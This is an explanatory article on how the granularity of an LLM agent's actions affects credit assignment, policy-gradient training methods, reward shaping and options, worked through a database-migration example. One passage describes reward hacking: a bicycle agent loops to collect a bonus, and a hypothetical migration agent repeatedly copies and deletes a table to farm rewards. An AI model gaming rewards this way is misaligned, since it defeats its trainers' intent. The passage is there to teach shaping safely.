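# How the size of an agent's actions affects credit assignment and the evaluation of consequences

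## What counts as an action, and what depends on the choice?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes some text, software carries out any command in that text and returns the result, and the model writes again. People who train, test or supervise agents talk about an agent's "actions", but the word can mean a single word fragment, one command, a stage of work that takes an hour, or everything the agent did between the request and the final report. The *unit of action* is whichever stretch of behaviour someone treats as one action. Sometimes the choice of unit is only bookkeeping, but at other times it may affect which behaviour training strengthens, how much damage an agent appears to do, and what the person overseeing it will approve.

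The question of what counts as an action predates language models. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and Sutton and Barto's textbook on it deliberately defines actions broadly. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an action can be setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor or deciding whether to go to graduate school. One exercise is about driving, where the actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of destination. Readers must decide whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether the choice is free. The chapter doesn't give an answer, and it describes such decisions as "more art than science".

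### One run at four levels

Suppose an agent has to move a table of customer records from an old database to a new one. It takes four turns: it copies the table to a file, deletes the original, loads the copy into the new database, and checks the result. (A sensible engineer would delete last. The awkward order is what makes the example useful.)

At the finest level, this run is a string of *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a score, the scores become probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws one token. Each draw is a choice from a finite list, but the number of possible strings grows quickly with length. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> strings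 of only 20 tokens, which might be about the length of a command that deletes a table.

The next level up is the *turn*, one complete model output between two observations. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment receives only finished outputs, so nothing outside the model reacts while it is still generating. Software then parses the output for an action and executes it, and the resulting observation becomes part of what the model reads next. The *tool call*, the part that acts on the outside world, may be a small fraction of the turn. In the set-up of *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), each turn has a block of reasoning and a separate block for the action. In the database run, the agent's second turn could be a long paragraph on why deletion is safe, followed by a one-line command to delete. Some researchers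 also work with *segments*, runs of tokens inside one output, such as a single reasoning step.

Simple arithmetic connects these levels. If turn $a_t$ consists of tokens $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,L}$, and $h_t$ is everything the model has read and written before that turn, then

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1}).$$

The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. So a model that picks one token at a time also assigns a probability to every possible turn, and we can describe the same weights as choosing tokens or as choosing whole turns.

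*Subgoals* are the level above turns, intermediate results that several turns are meant to achieve. Copying and deleting together get the table out of the old system, and loading and checking get it into the new one. Reinforcement learning formalizes longer actions as *options*, each with its own starting condition, internal policy and stopping rule. The *plan* is the top level, the whole sequence the agent intends to carry out, here "migrate the customer table". The *trajectory* is the record of what the agent did, with all observations and rewards.

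Real runs are much longer than four turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on language-model training, puts a single answer to a maths problem at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agent runs take from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more; in one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A run of that length contains one action if the unit is the whole run, about 64 if it is the turn, and many thousands if it is the token.

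It matters whether two runs differ in their tokens or in their actions. They could phrase the delete command differently and have exactly the same effect on the database, or differ by one token in the table's name and delete different data. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it looks up the account, and in a third it recommends escalation to a human. The runs may have diverged because of a difference in sampled tokens, but the customer experiences a difference in actions.

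### Four jobs for the same word

The model chooses in tokens. Nobody else has to use that unit.

Whoever trains the agent decides where the reward goes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places a reward on the token that ends each turn and computes the training loss only on the agent's own tokens, leaving out text from the environment. Ren and colleagues study a sparser arrangement, with a single reward per run on the last token the agent writes.

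Anyone measuring the agent's effects on the world has to decide when to check for them. Checking the database after each command gives a different record of events from comparing it before and after the job. An *overseer*, the person or model that approves, scores or blocks the agent's behaviour, must also decide whether to approve each command as it arrives, read the plan beforehand, or inspect the finished result.

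In the database run, the model could choose one token at a time, training could reward the whole trajectory, a monitoring tool could log effects turn by turn, and a manager could have approved a one-sentence plan. These arrangements are all ordinary and can coexist. Problems arise when someone reaches a conclusion using one unit and applies it to another.

### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent's *state* is the information about the past that makes a difference to the future. For a language-model agent, the text so far (the task, the agent's own outputs and the observations) usually stands in for the state. This text is often incomplete, so Zhang treats agent tasks as only partially observed. For example, the text may not show whether the old database has a backup.

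A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward* is a number that arrives after an action, and the *return* is the total reward from some point on, sometimes with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1. If $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the return measures only whether the agent completed the job.

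The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state if the agent follows policy $\pi$. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a hole of golf in which each stroke gives a reward of −1. A player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee's value under that policy is −6. If the player also uses a driver, the same tee has a higher value. A value therefore depends on a *continuation policy*, an assumption about what the agent will do next.

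Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The *advantage* of the action is the difference

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than what the agent does on average in that state. An action can have a negative advantage in a run that succeeds, or a positive one in a run that fails. Nobody knows the true values for a realistic task, so many training methods estimate them with a learned model called a *critic*.

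### Many decisions, one result

*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to the return. Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions went into it, so Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only when the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that systems for which this holds are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

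Minsky also discussed a program that seemed to fail because it assigned credit to units that were too small. Friedberg had built it to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 random instructions, ran them, and used success or failure to reinforce individual instructions in their fixed locations. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, since an instruction does little by itself. He agreed with Newell that reaching a goal should reinforce its subgoals. One failed program is weak evidence for a general rule, and Minsky thought the steps in its search were also too small, but the suspicion that credit assignment goes wrong when the unit is too small dates from this analysis.

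Language-model agents can have the opposite problem. Zhang notes that when training gives the entire run a single score, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

### How a reward becomes a training signal

Most training of this kind uses a *policy gradient*. The agent attempts the task, the trainer estimates an advantage for each action it took, and an update to the model's weights makes actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative ones less probable. In symbols, the update follows

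$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change of weights that would most increase the probability of action $a_t$. The advantage decides the sign and size of the push. One could use the raw return in its place, but then, with rewards of 0 and 1, every action in a successful run gets a push upwards and failures teach nothing directly. Subtracting a baseline, such as the value of the state, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and usually makes it much less noisy. Methods differ mainly in where they get $A_t$.

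PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, gets it from a critic. At each step the method compares the critic's estimate before the action with the reward received plus the estimate after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the outlook improved, $\delta_t$ is positive. The advantage is a weighted sum, $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, in which the parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later terms count towards the present action. PPO also tracks the *importance ratio*, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Once that ratio has moved beyond a small band around 1, upwards for a positive advantage or downwards for a negative one, moving it further no longer improves the objective. In language-model training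 the action in these formulas is normally a token, so PPO can give two tokens in the same turn different credit, though how well it does so depends on the critic.

GRPO does without a critic and compares whole attempts with each other. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the method, the model produces a group of outputs for the same question (64 in that work), a reward model scores each one, and the advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

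$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Every token in the output receives that same number. Take a group of four runs in which two succeed with reward 1 and two fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each token in a successful run gets +1 and each token in a failed run gets −1, whatever it contributed. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, a variant of what the field calls process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which scores only the result.)

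Researchers disagree about which unit belongs in these formulas. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the token is an unnecessarily small unit for training on human preferences. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and each new token changes the context in a fully predictable way, so the entire answer can count as one action and the task as a single choice. That argument seems sound for one answer to one prompt, but it does not extend to a whole agent run, because the database responds between turns in ways the model can't predict with certainty. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When complete outputs are the actions, a single-turn task is one choice, while a multi-turn task is still a sequence of decisions with real changes of state between them. *Agent-R1* (2025) also uses a round of interaction as its basic unit for training.

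### The database example in numbers

The database run uses two sets of figures, both invented for illustration. The first is the chance that the migration will succeed, given what has happened so far and assuming that the agent keeps following its usual policy. This chance is the value of the state if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. The second is data availability, which is 1 if customers can reach their records and 0 if they can't.

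| Point in the run | Chance of success | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 |
| After turn 1: copy the table | 0.7 | 1 |
| After turn 2: delete the original | 0.6 | 0 |
| After turn 3: load the copy into the new database | 0.8 | 1 |
| After turn 4: check the result | 1.0 | 1 |

Half of the agent's attempts at this task succeed, and the table follows one that does. The chance of success rises when the copy completes. It falls slightly once the original is gone, because a fault in the copy would then be hard to repair. Customers also lose access until the copy is in place. By the end, the migration has worked and the data is available again. The reward depends only on whether the job succeeds, not on whether customers had access along the way.

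The trainer must decide whether the deletion in turn 2 deserves some of the credit for the success. An analyst of side effects must decide whether the agent caused any disruption, given that the data was available both before and after the job. The overseer must decide whether to allow the deletion, which may look reckless on its own but routine as part of a migration plan. Each answer may depend on whether the unit of action is the token, the turn, the subgoal or the plan.

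## When does regrouping actions leave the learning signal unchanged?

Under some conditions, training is the same whether the database migration counts as one action, four turns or a few hundred tokens, because the log probabilities of successive steps add up, and so do their exact advantages. Most practical methods break at least one of these conditions, and the effects range from extra noise to an update in the wrong direction.

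### Why the unit can drop out of the gradient

A turn's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1}).$$

So the change of weights that favours the whole deletion turn is the sum of the changes that favour each of its tokens. Now suppose the only reward is the final one, $R$, and the trainer multiplies everything by the same number, $R - b$, where $b$ is a baseline. One run then contributes

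$$(R-b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) = (R-b)\sum_t \sum_i \nabla \log \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1}).$$

The actions are turns on the left side and tokens on the right, but both sides are the same vector. With a baseline of 0.5, a successful migration gets a weight of +0.5 either way.

Ren and colleagues prove this as a lemma, which requires that the two descriptions cover the same tokens, that they share their rewards and stopping rule, and that there is no discounting. The database's replies don't invalidate the result, because their probabilities don't depend on the model's weights and so vanish from the gradient. Mao, Dong and Dou (2025), in *GPG*, prove a more general version for text that a model generates, which allows the output to be split into any number of segments of any length. One token per segment gives the usual token-level policy gradient, and a single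 segment gives the whole-response form that they identify with GRPO.

Mao and colleagues also trained tool-using agents with a method that cuts runs at markers such as the start of a tool call. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 58.3 over ten benchmarks, against 56.5 for GRPO. The cutting alone can't explain that gain, because by the theorem it leaves the learning signal unchanged. The method also samples extra continuations from each cut and compares runs that share a beginning, and these steps seem more likely to have caused the gain.

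The condition on discounting is often easy to meet. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), virtually all implementations of training on human preferences set $\gamma = 1$, whether the action is a token or the whole response.

### Exact credit adds up

In the database run, the chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If each turn's advantage is the change it makes in that chance, the four turns get +0.2, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2, which sum to +0.5. The sum is telescoping, meaning that the middle values cancel and leave only the end minus the start. Grouping the turns into subgoals gives +0.1 for copying and deleting and +0.4 for loading and checking. The total is still +0.5, but the harmful step is now part of a subgoal with positive credit.

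(Equating the change in value with the advantage assumes that the database replied as expected. A surprise, such as a disk error, would mix luck into the change. Nothing replies inside a turn, so there the exact token advantages always sum to the turn's exact advantage, as Ren and colleagues show.)

On average, training on subgoals wouldn't teach the agent to delete early. To see why, suppose again with invented numbers that after copying the table, the agent deletes the original half the time and keeps it half the time. Its chance of success is 0.6 if it deletes and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.7, as before. Suppose a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of deleting, controls this choice. The gradient of the choice's log-probability with respect to this weight is +0.5 when the agent deletes and −0.5 when it doesn't. Training changes the weight in proportion to this gradient times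 the credit.

| Unit that receives credit | Push if it deletes | Push if it keeps the original | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Subgoal | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Whole run | +0.25 or −0.25, depending on the result | −0.25 or +0.25, depending on the result | −0.05 |

All three units discourage early deletion by the same amount on average, but their credits vary differently from run to run. With turns, every run discourages it. With subgoals, half the runs encourage it, and with whole runs 40% do, by a larger amount. The trainer therefore needs more runs to find the same direction with a coarse unit. The turn-level credits are better because their baseline, 0.7, accounts for the copy having already succeeded. That baseline depends only on what happened before the action, so it changes only the noise.

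The same cancellation underlies a much older result about extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which rewards a designer can add along the way without changing which policy is best. One can assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and pay the agent

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Take the chance of success as the potential, set it to zero once the run is over, and leave out discounting. The agent then collects +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2 for the first three turns, and for the last one the final reward minus the remaining potential, 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. These are the turn advantages again. Paying at subgoal boundaries instead would give +0.1 and +0.4 and leave the best policy unchanged.

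Added rewards without this structure can teach the wrong behavior. In one early experiment, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again. A migration agent with a bonus for every completed copy could copy the table, delete the copy, and start over. A potential prevents this because losing the copy subtracts exactly the reward that making it added. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. So a potential can speed up learning a great deal without changing the best policy.

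### What breaks the equality

Discounting per token instead of per turn changes the task, because an agent can then raise its return by writing less before it acts, whether or not the reasoning was useful. Suppose each of the four turns has 50 tokens, 200 in all. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the final reward keeps $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ of its weight at the start of the run. With the same discount per token, it keeps $0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004$.

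The trace-decay parameter $\lambda$ in PPO follows the same arithmetic, but with an exact critic it affects only the noise, because the later terms it fades out average zero. With an imperfect critic, $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic rather than the actual result. A decay of 0.95 per token reaches about 20 tokens ahead, so credit for the deletion would come almost entirely from the critic's predictions during the rest of that turn. With the same decay per turn, the end of the migration would keep most of its weight.

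When the critic makes errors within a turn, switching between token-level and turn-level actions can reverse the update. Ren and colleagues construct a four-token turn in which the first token decides between a reward of 0.55 and one of 0.45. Their critic is exactly right at the start and end of the turn, but in between it predicts 0.35 after the better choice and 0.65 after the worse one. With $\lambda = 0.8$ per token, the token-level estimate of the better choice's advantage is about −0.048, so training makes that choice less likely. The turn-level estimate uses only the values at the boundaries and gives the correct +0.05. The example shows that this reversal can happen even for tiny updates, but not how often it does. Errors at turn boundaries would affect both estimates.

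**Importance ratios.** Trainers often use one large batch of runs for several updates. From the second update on, the data comes from a slightly outdated policy, which the importance ratio is meant to correct for. A long action's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, while token-level methods use each token's ratio separately. If 200 tokens each become 1% more probable, every token's ratio is 1.01, but the ratio for the whole action is $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$.

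Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when the difference is harmless. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t,$$

and the token-level objective has nearly the same gradient as the sequence-level one. For 200 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the product and the approximation are both about 1.02. With $\delta_t = 0.01$ they are 7.3 and 3. At the old policy itself all ratios equal 1 and the gradients coincide exactly, so the first update is safe and the trouble grows with each one after it.

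The token version does not account for how choices combine. Suppose the agent writes two names that must match, choosing each at random from the same two forms. A match earns +1 and a mismatch −1. If an update makes the first form slightly more likely for both names, matches become more common. The product of the ratios reflects this improvement, but the sum of the separate ratios gives an expected gain of exactly zero, because neither form is better on its own.

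PPO often clips the probability ratio to a range of about 0.8 to 1.2. In the example of 200 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, every token stays within that range, but the ratio for the whole sequence is far outside it. Conversely, one token's ratio can jump to 1.5, and that token can lose its gradient while the rest of the command continues to train.

**Averaging by length.** GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of a 100-token failure gets ten times the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token failure. In agent runs, averaging over all tokens gives a 200-token turn twenty times the weight of a 10-token turn, while averaging within each turn first gives them equal weight. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* directly tests length averaging on competition mathematics. Training remained stable but performance was worse, which fits the theory,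 since the averaged objective no longer approximates the real one.

### Turns against tokens in long agent runs

The October 2026 paper by Ren and colleagues works out how much token-level ratios could cost an agent. It uses an improvement bound, a guarantee that the real gain from an update is at least the predicted gain minus a penalty. The prediction comes from runs of the old policy, and the penalty allows for the new policy reaching situations that the old runs rarely visited. For a run of $T+1$ turns,

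$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge S_{\text{turn}} - 2A_{\max}\,T(T+1)\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $S_{\text{turn}}$ is the predicted gain with turn-level ratios, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the old and new policies in the probability of any set of complete turns. Token-level ratios reduce the guarantee by a further $2(T+1)A^{\text{tok}}_{\max}L(L-1)\alpha_{\text{tok}}^2$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn, and $A^{\text{tok}}_{\max}$ and $\alpha_{\text{tok}}$ are the token-level counterparts of $A_{\max}$ and $\alpha$. The extra term arises because a token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it.

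To compare these penalties, let $\Delta$ be the most the policy may change per turn, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. The turn-level penalty is then $T(T+1)\Delta$, and the extra token-level penalty is $(T+1)(L-1)\Delta$. For four turns of 50 tokens, these are $12\Delta$ and $196\Delta$. If $\Delta = 0.01$, the turn-level guarantee is reduced by 0.12, and a good update might improve the reward by more than that. The token-level guarantee is reduced by both penalties, a total of 2.08, which is more than twice the largest possible improvement.

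This doesn't prove that token-level training performs worse. A bound describes the worst case, and the token-level bound is looser by construction because it is the turn-level bound with another term subtracted. The turn-level guarantee also weakens quickly as runs get longer. At 64 turns, with the same $\Delta$, its penalty is about 40, so the bound guarantees nothing either. The main theorem assumes exact advantages (a further result adds a penalty for errors), and PPO's clipping doesn't hold the policy within any such limit. I would therefore treat the bounds as a reason to try turn-level ratios, but base the decision to adopt them on experiments.

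The paper's second argument draws on a trained critic's values in 2,048 runs, containing 16,323 turns, from eight checkpoints of one search agent. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the critic's values, and in 93.8% of runs the variance between turns was larger than the variance within them. These figures are only partial support for treating the turn as the natural unit, because turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the squared changes from one token to the next. Most of the change happened within turns, in small steps over many tokens. The values are also the critic's estimates for a single agent, and may not match the true values.

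The method that Ren and colleagues built on these findings, Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), uses both levels. It first estimates an advantage for each turn, with trace decay applied once per turn. It then adjusts the credit of individual tokens:

$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \beta\,(A_{t,i}^{\text{local}} - \text{mean}_i\,A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}).$$

The adjustments sum to zero within a turn, so the tokens' average credit remains the turn's advantage. If the deletion turn has an advantage of −0.1, a token whose local signal is 0.3 below the turn's mean gets −0.4 when $\beta = 1$, and the other tokens' adjustments total +0.3. MPO also gives every token the ratio for the complete turn.

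The team trained models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on search, tool use and office automation, and MPO scored highest on all nine measures at both sizes. The smaller model's results on three sets of difficult research and knowledge questions help separate the effects of MPO's components. Each result is the percentage of questions the agent answers correctly on a single attempt.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
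|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.34 | 33.92 | 8.51 |
| PPO | 40.85 | 31.71 | 7.22 |
| MPO without token adjustments | 41.80 | 34.20 | 7.88 |
| MPO with token-level ratios | 45.72 | 36.35 | 8.89 |
| Full MPO | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |

Giving every token in a turn the same credit beat PPO's token-level credit, but by less than a point on BrowseComp-Plus. Adding the token adjustments gained 6.28 points there. Switching from token-level to turn-level ratios gained 2.36 points, and 2.05 with the larger model. So a large part of the benefit came from distinguishing tokens within turns, which one wouldn't expect from the argument for treating the turn as the unit. Doubling the adjustment strength $\beta$ to 2 reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score to 45.14.

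The researchers trained each ablation setting once and evaluated its best checkpoint five times, which averages out luck in the evaluation but not in the training. Differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The 6-point gap is harder to dismiss, particularly because $\beta = 0.5$ scored between the two settings on all three benchmarks.

### Is a response one action or many?

The argument for treating a whole response as one action relies on experiments as well as on the structure of the task. In *Back to Basics*, GPT-4 compared model summaries with reference summaries. It preferred the model's summary 70.7% of the time when policy gradient treated the whole response as one action, and 70.4% when it treated each token as an action and used a learned baseline. On two dialogue set-ups, the whole-response version had win rates of 37.9% and 55.3%, compared with 36.4% and 52.3% for the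 per-token version. These similar results are about what the invariance predicts, since the two versions differ mainly in their baselines.

PPO did much worse, with 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%. Its reliance on the critic may explain the gap, but its action size can't, because the token-level policy gradient uses the same one. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ moved from 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, towards 0, where it replaces most of the result. PPO's dialogue responses in one set-up also averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for the whole-response method, so that run may have gone wrong in other ways. These results support treating a short response as one action, but they are weak evidence about agents, whose runs are thousands of times longer and include replies from an environment.

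Rafailov and colleagues came to the question from the other side in *From r to Q* (2024). They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it by treating each response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again with tokens as actions and concluded that a language model always encodes the optimal action values for *some* token-level reward. In the summary given by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), each token receives an implied reward of

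$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to it. A token gets a positive reward if training has made it more probable.

The derivation is another telescoping sum. In *2D-DPO* (2024), the total reward of a response equals the value of the starting state plus the sum of these log-ratios. Two responses to the same prompt share a starting state, so its value cancels in the comparison. The two readings of DPO are therefore compatible and give the same training loss. I don't think this shows that the token rewards identify which words made a response better. By the result on potentials, one could shift reward between tokens in many ways that change the totals for all responses to a prompt by the same amount, if at all, and the preference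 data would fit equally well.

In July 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba reported that training very large models with GRPO could collapse irreversibly. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the collapse to GRPO's token-level importance ratios. They argued that an importance ratio corrects a distribution mismatch only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has one sample at each token position. The ratios therefore add noise, which accumulates over long responses. Because the reward is given to the whole response, they argued that the ratio and the clipping should also apply to the whole response, on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward".

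Their method, GSPO, uses the ratio

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

the geometric mean of the token ratios in response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. Every token in the response gets this same factor, and clipping removes whole responses. The mean keeps long responses from producing enormous ratios, but it also makes the band very narrow, about 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their experiments, where GRPO used 0.8 to 1.27. If one token in a successful 200-token response doubles in probability, $s_i$ is about 1.0035 and the entire response drops out of the update. In a 10,000-token response the same change gives 1.00007 and everything stays in. GRPO would drop only the one token in both cases.

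In a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster with the same amount of computation. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its parts, called experts, to process each token. After each update, roughly 10% of the experts active for a given response changed, which made token ratios fluctuate wildly. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also traces instability in GRPO to tokens with extreme ratios.

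Later work has confirmed these failures but weakened the explanation for them. GSPO's ratio isn't the true importance ratio of the response, since taking the mean can turn a ratio of 7.3 into 1.01. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the ratio from a close variant of GSPO and kept only the clipping of whole responses. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping.

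In December 2025, members of the same Qwen team returned to a token-level objective in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They justified it with the first-order approximation above and tested it over hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When they used each batch for a single update, plain policy gradient was the most stable method, as long as token-level ratios corrected for small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Without that correction, training collapsed quickly. When they used batches for several updates, stable training needed both clipping and the reuse of expert choices. Clipping individual tokens "worked decently", but they left a comparison with clipping whole responses for later. These results suggest that keeping the new policy close to the old one matters more than matching the unit of the objective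 to that of the reward.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's shared ratio obscures the credit of individual tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) objects that it doesn't distinguish the stages of a long chain of reasoning. The first proposes mixing token and sequence ratios, and the second proposes using ratios for segments. The complaint about credit seems partly misplaced. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and although its ratios vary by token, they measure how much each token's probability has changed, not whether the token helped. GSPO also has a variant that accepts a separate advantage for every token, intended for settings such as multi-turn training.

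The evidence for agents is mixed. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO as its only training algorithm because token ratios become unstable over long runs, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it for search agents. But in Ren and colleagues' comparison, GSPO scored slightly lower than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus at both model sizes (38.56 against 39.34, and 40.22 against 41.83) and higher on GAIA and office automation. On BrowseComp-Plus and office automation, both methods trailed PPO, the only one of the three that could give different turns different credit. The gap was wider on automation, where the smaller model scored 11.67 with PPO, 5.22 with GSPO and 4.33 with GRPO.

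## What do longer actions gain and lose in reinforcement learning?

The invariance results in the previous section apply when the agent behaves the same way and the trainer only groups its behaviour differently. An agent can also *commit* to a longer action, choosing once and following that choice for several steps. This affects what the agent tries, how quickly it can change course, and how far back a single update carries information about a reward. Researchers have studied such commitments for decades, mostly in mazes, video games and simulated robots, where they can choose how long an action lasts.

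### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard framework, in which longer actions are called options. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses the actions while it runs, and a termination condition giving the probability of stopping in each state. One of the paper's examples is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can compare short and long actions on the same scale.

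In the database run, "get the data out" could be an option. It can start whenever the old database is online, its policy issues the copy and delete commands, and it stops when the original is gone.

Q-learning is a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. After an action, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$, lasts $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$, the update is

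$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected along the way and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If $k = 1$, this is ordinary Q-learning. The factor $\gamma^k$ counts steps and not options, so grouping steps doesn't make later rewards look closer than they are.

Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn. The agent repeats the same successful migration, with a reward of 1 at the end, and updates each action's estimate as soon as that action finishes. The table shows which estimates become correct in each run.

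| Run | Each turn is an action | Two turns make an option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 1 | Load and check: 0.9 |
| 2 | Load: 0.9 | Copy and delete: 0.729 |
| 3 | Delete: 0.81 | |
| 4 | Copy: 0.729 | |

Both agents reach an estimate of 0.729 for the start of the job, but the one with options needs two runs instead of four. If each of 200 tokens were an action, an agent would need 200 runs. This delay affects methods that use *bootstrapping*, which means building each estimate from the next one. GRPO avoids the delay by giving the final score to every token at once, but this adds noise.

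Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the speed-up on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. In each round, their planning method recalculated the value of every cell from a known model of the grid. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With eight options for walking to a hallway, they spread room by room and covered the whole grid in two rounds. That test favoured options because the goal was a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task, so the agent also needed single moves.

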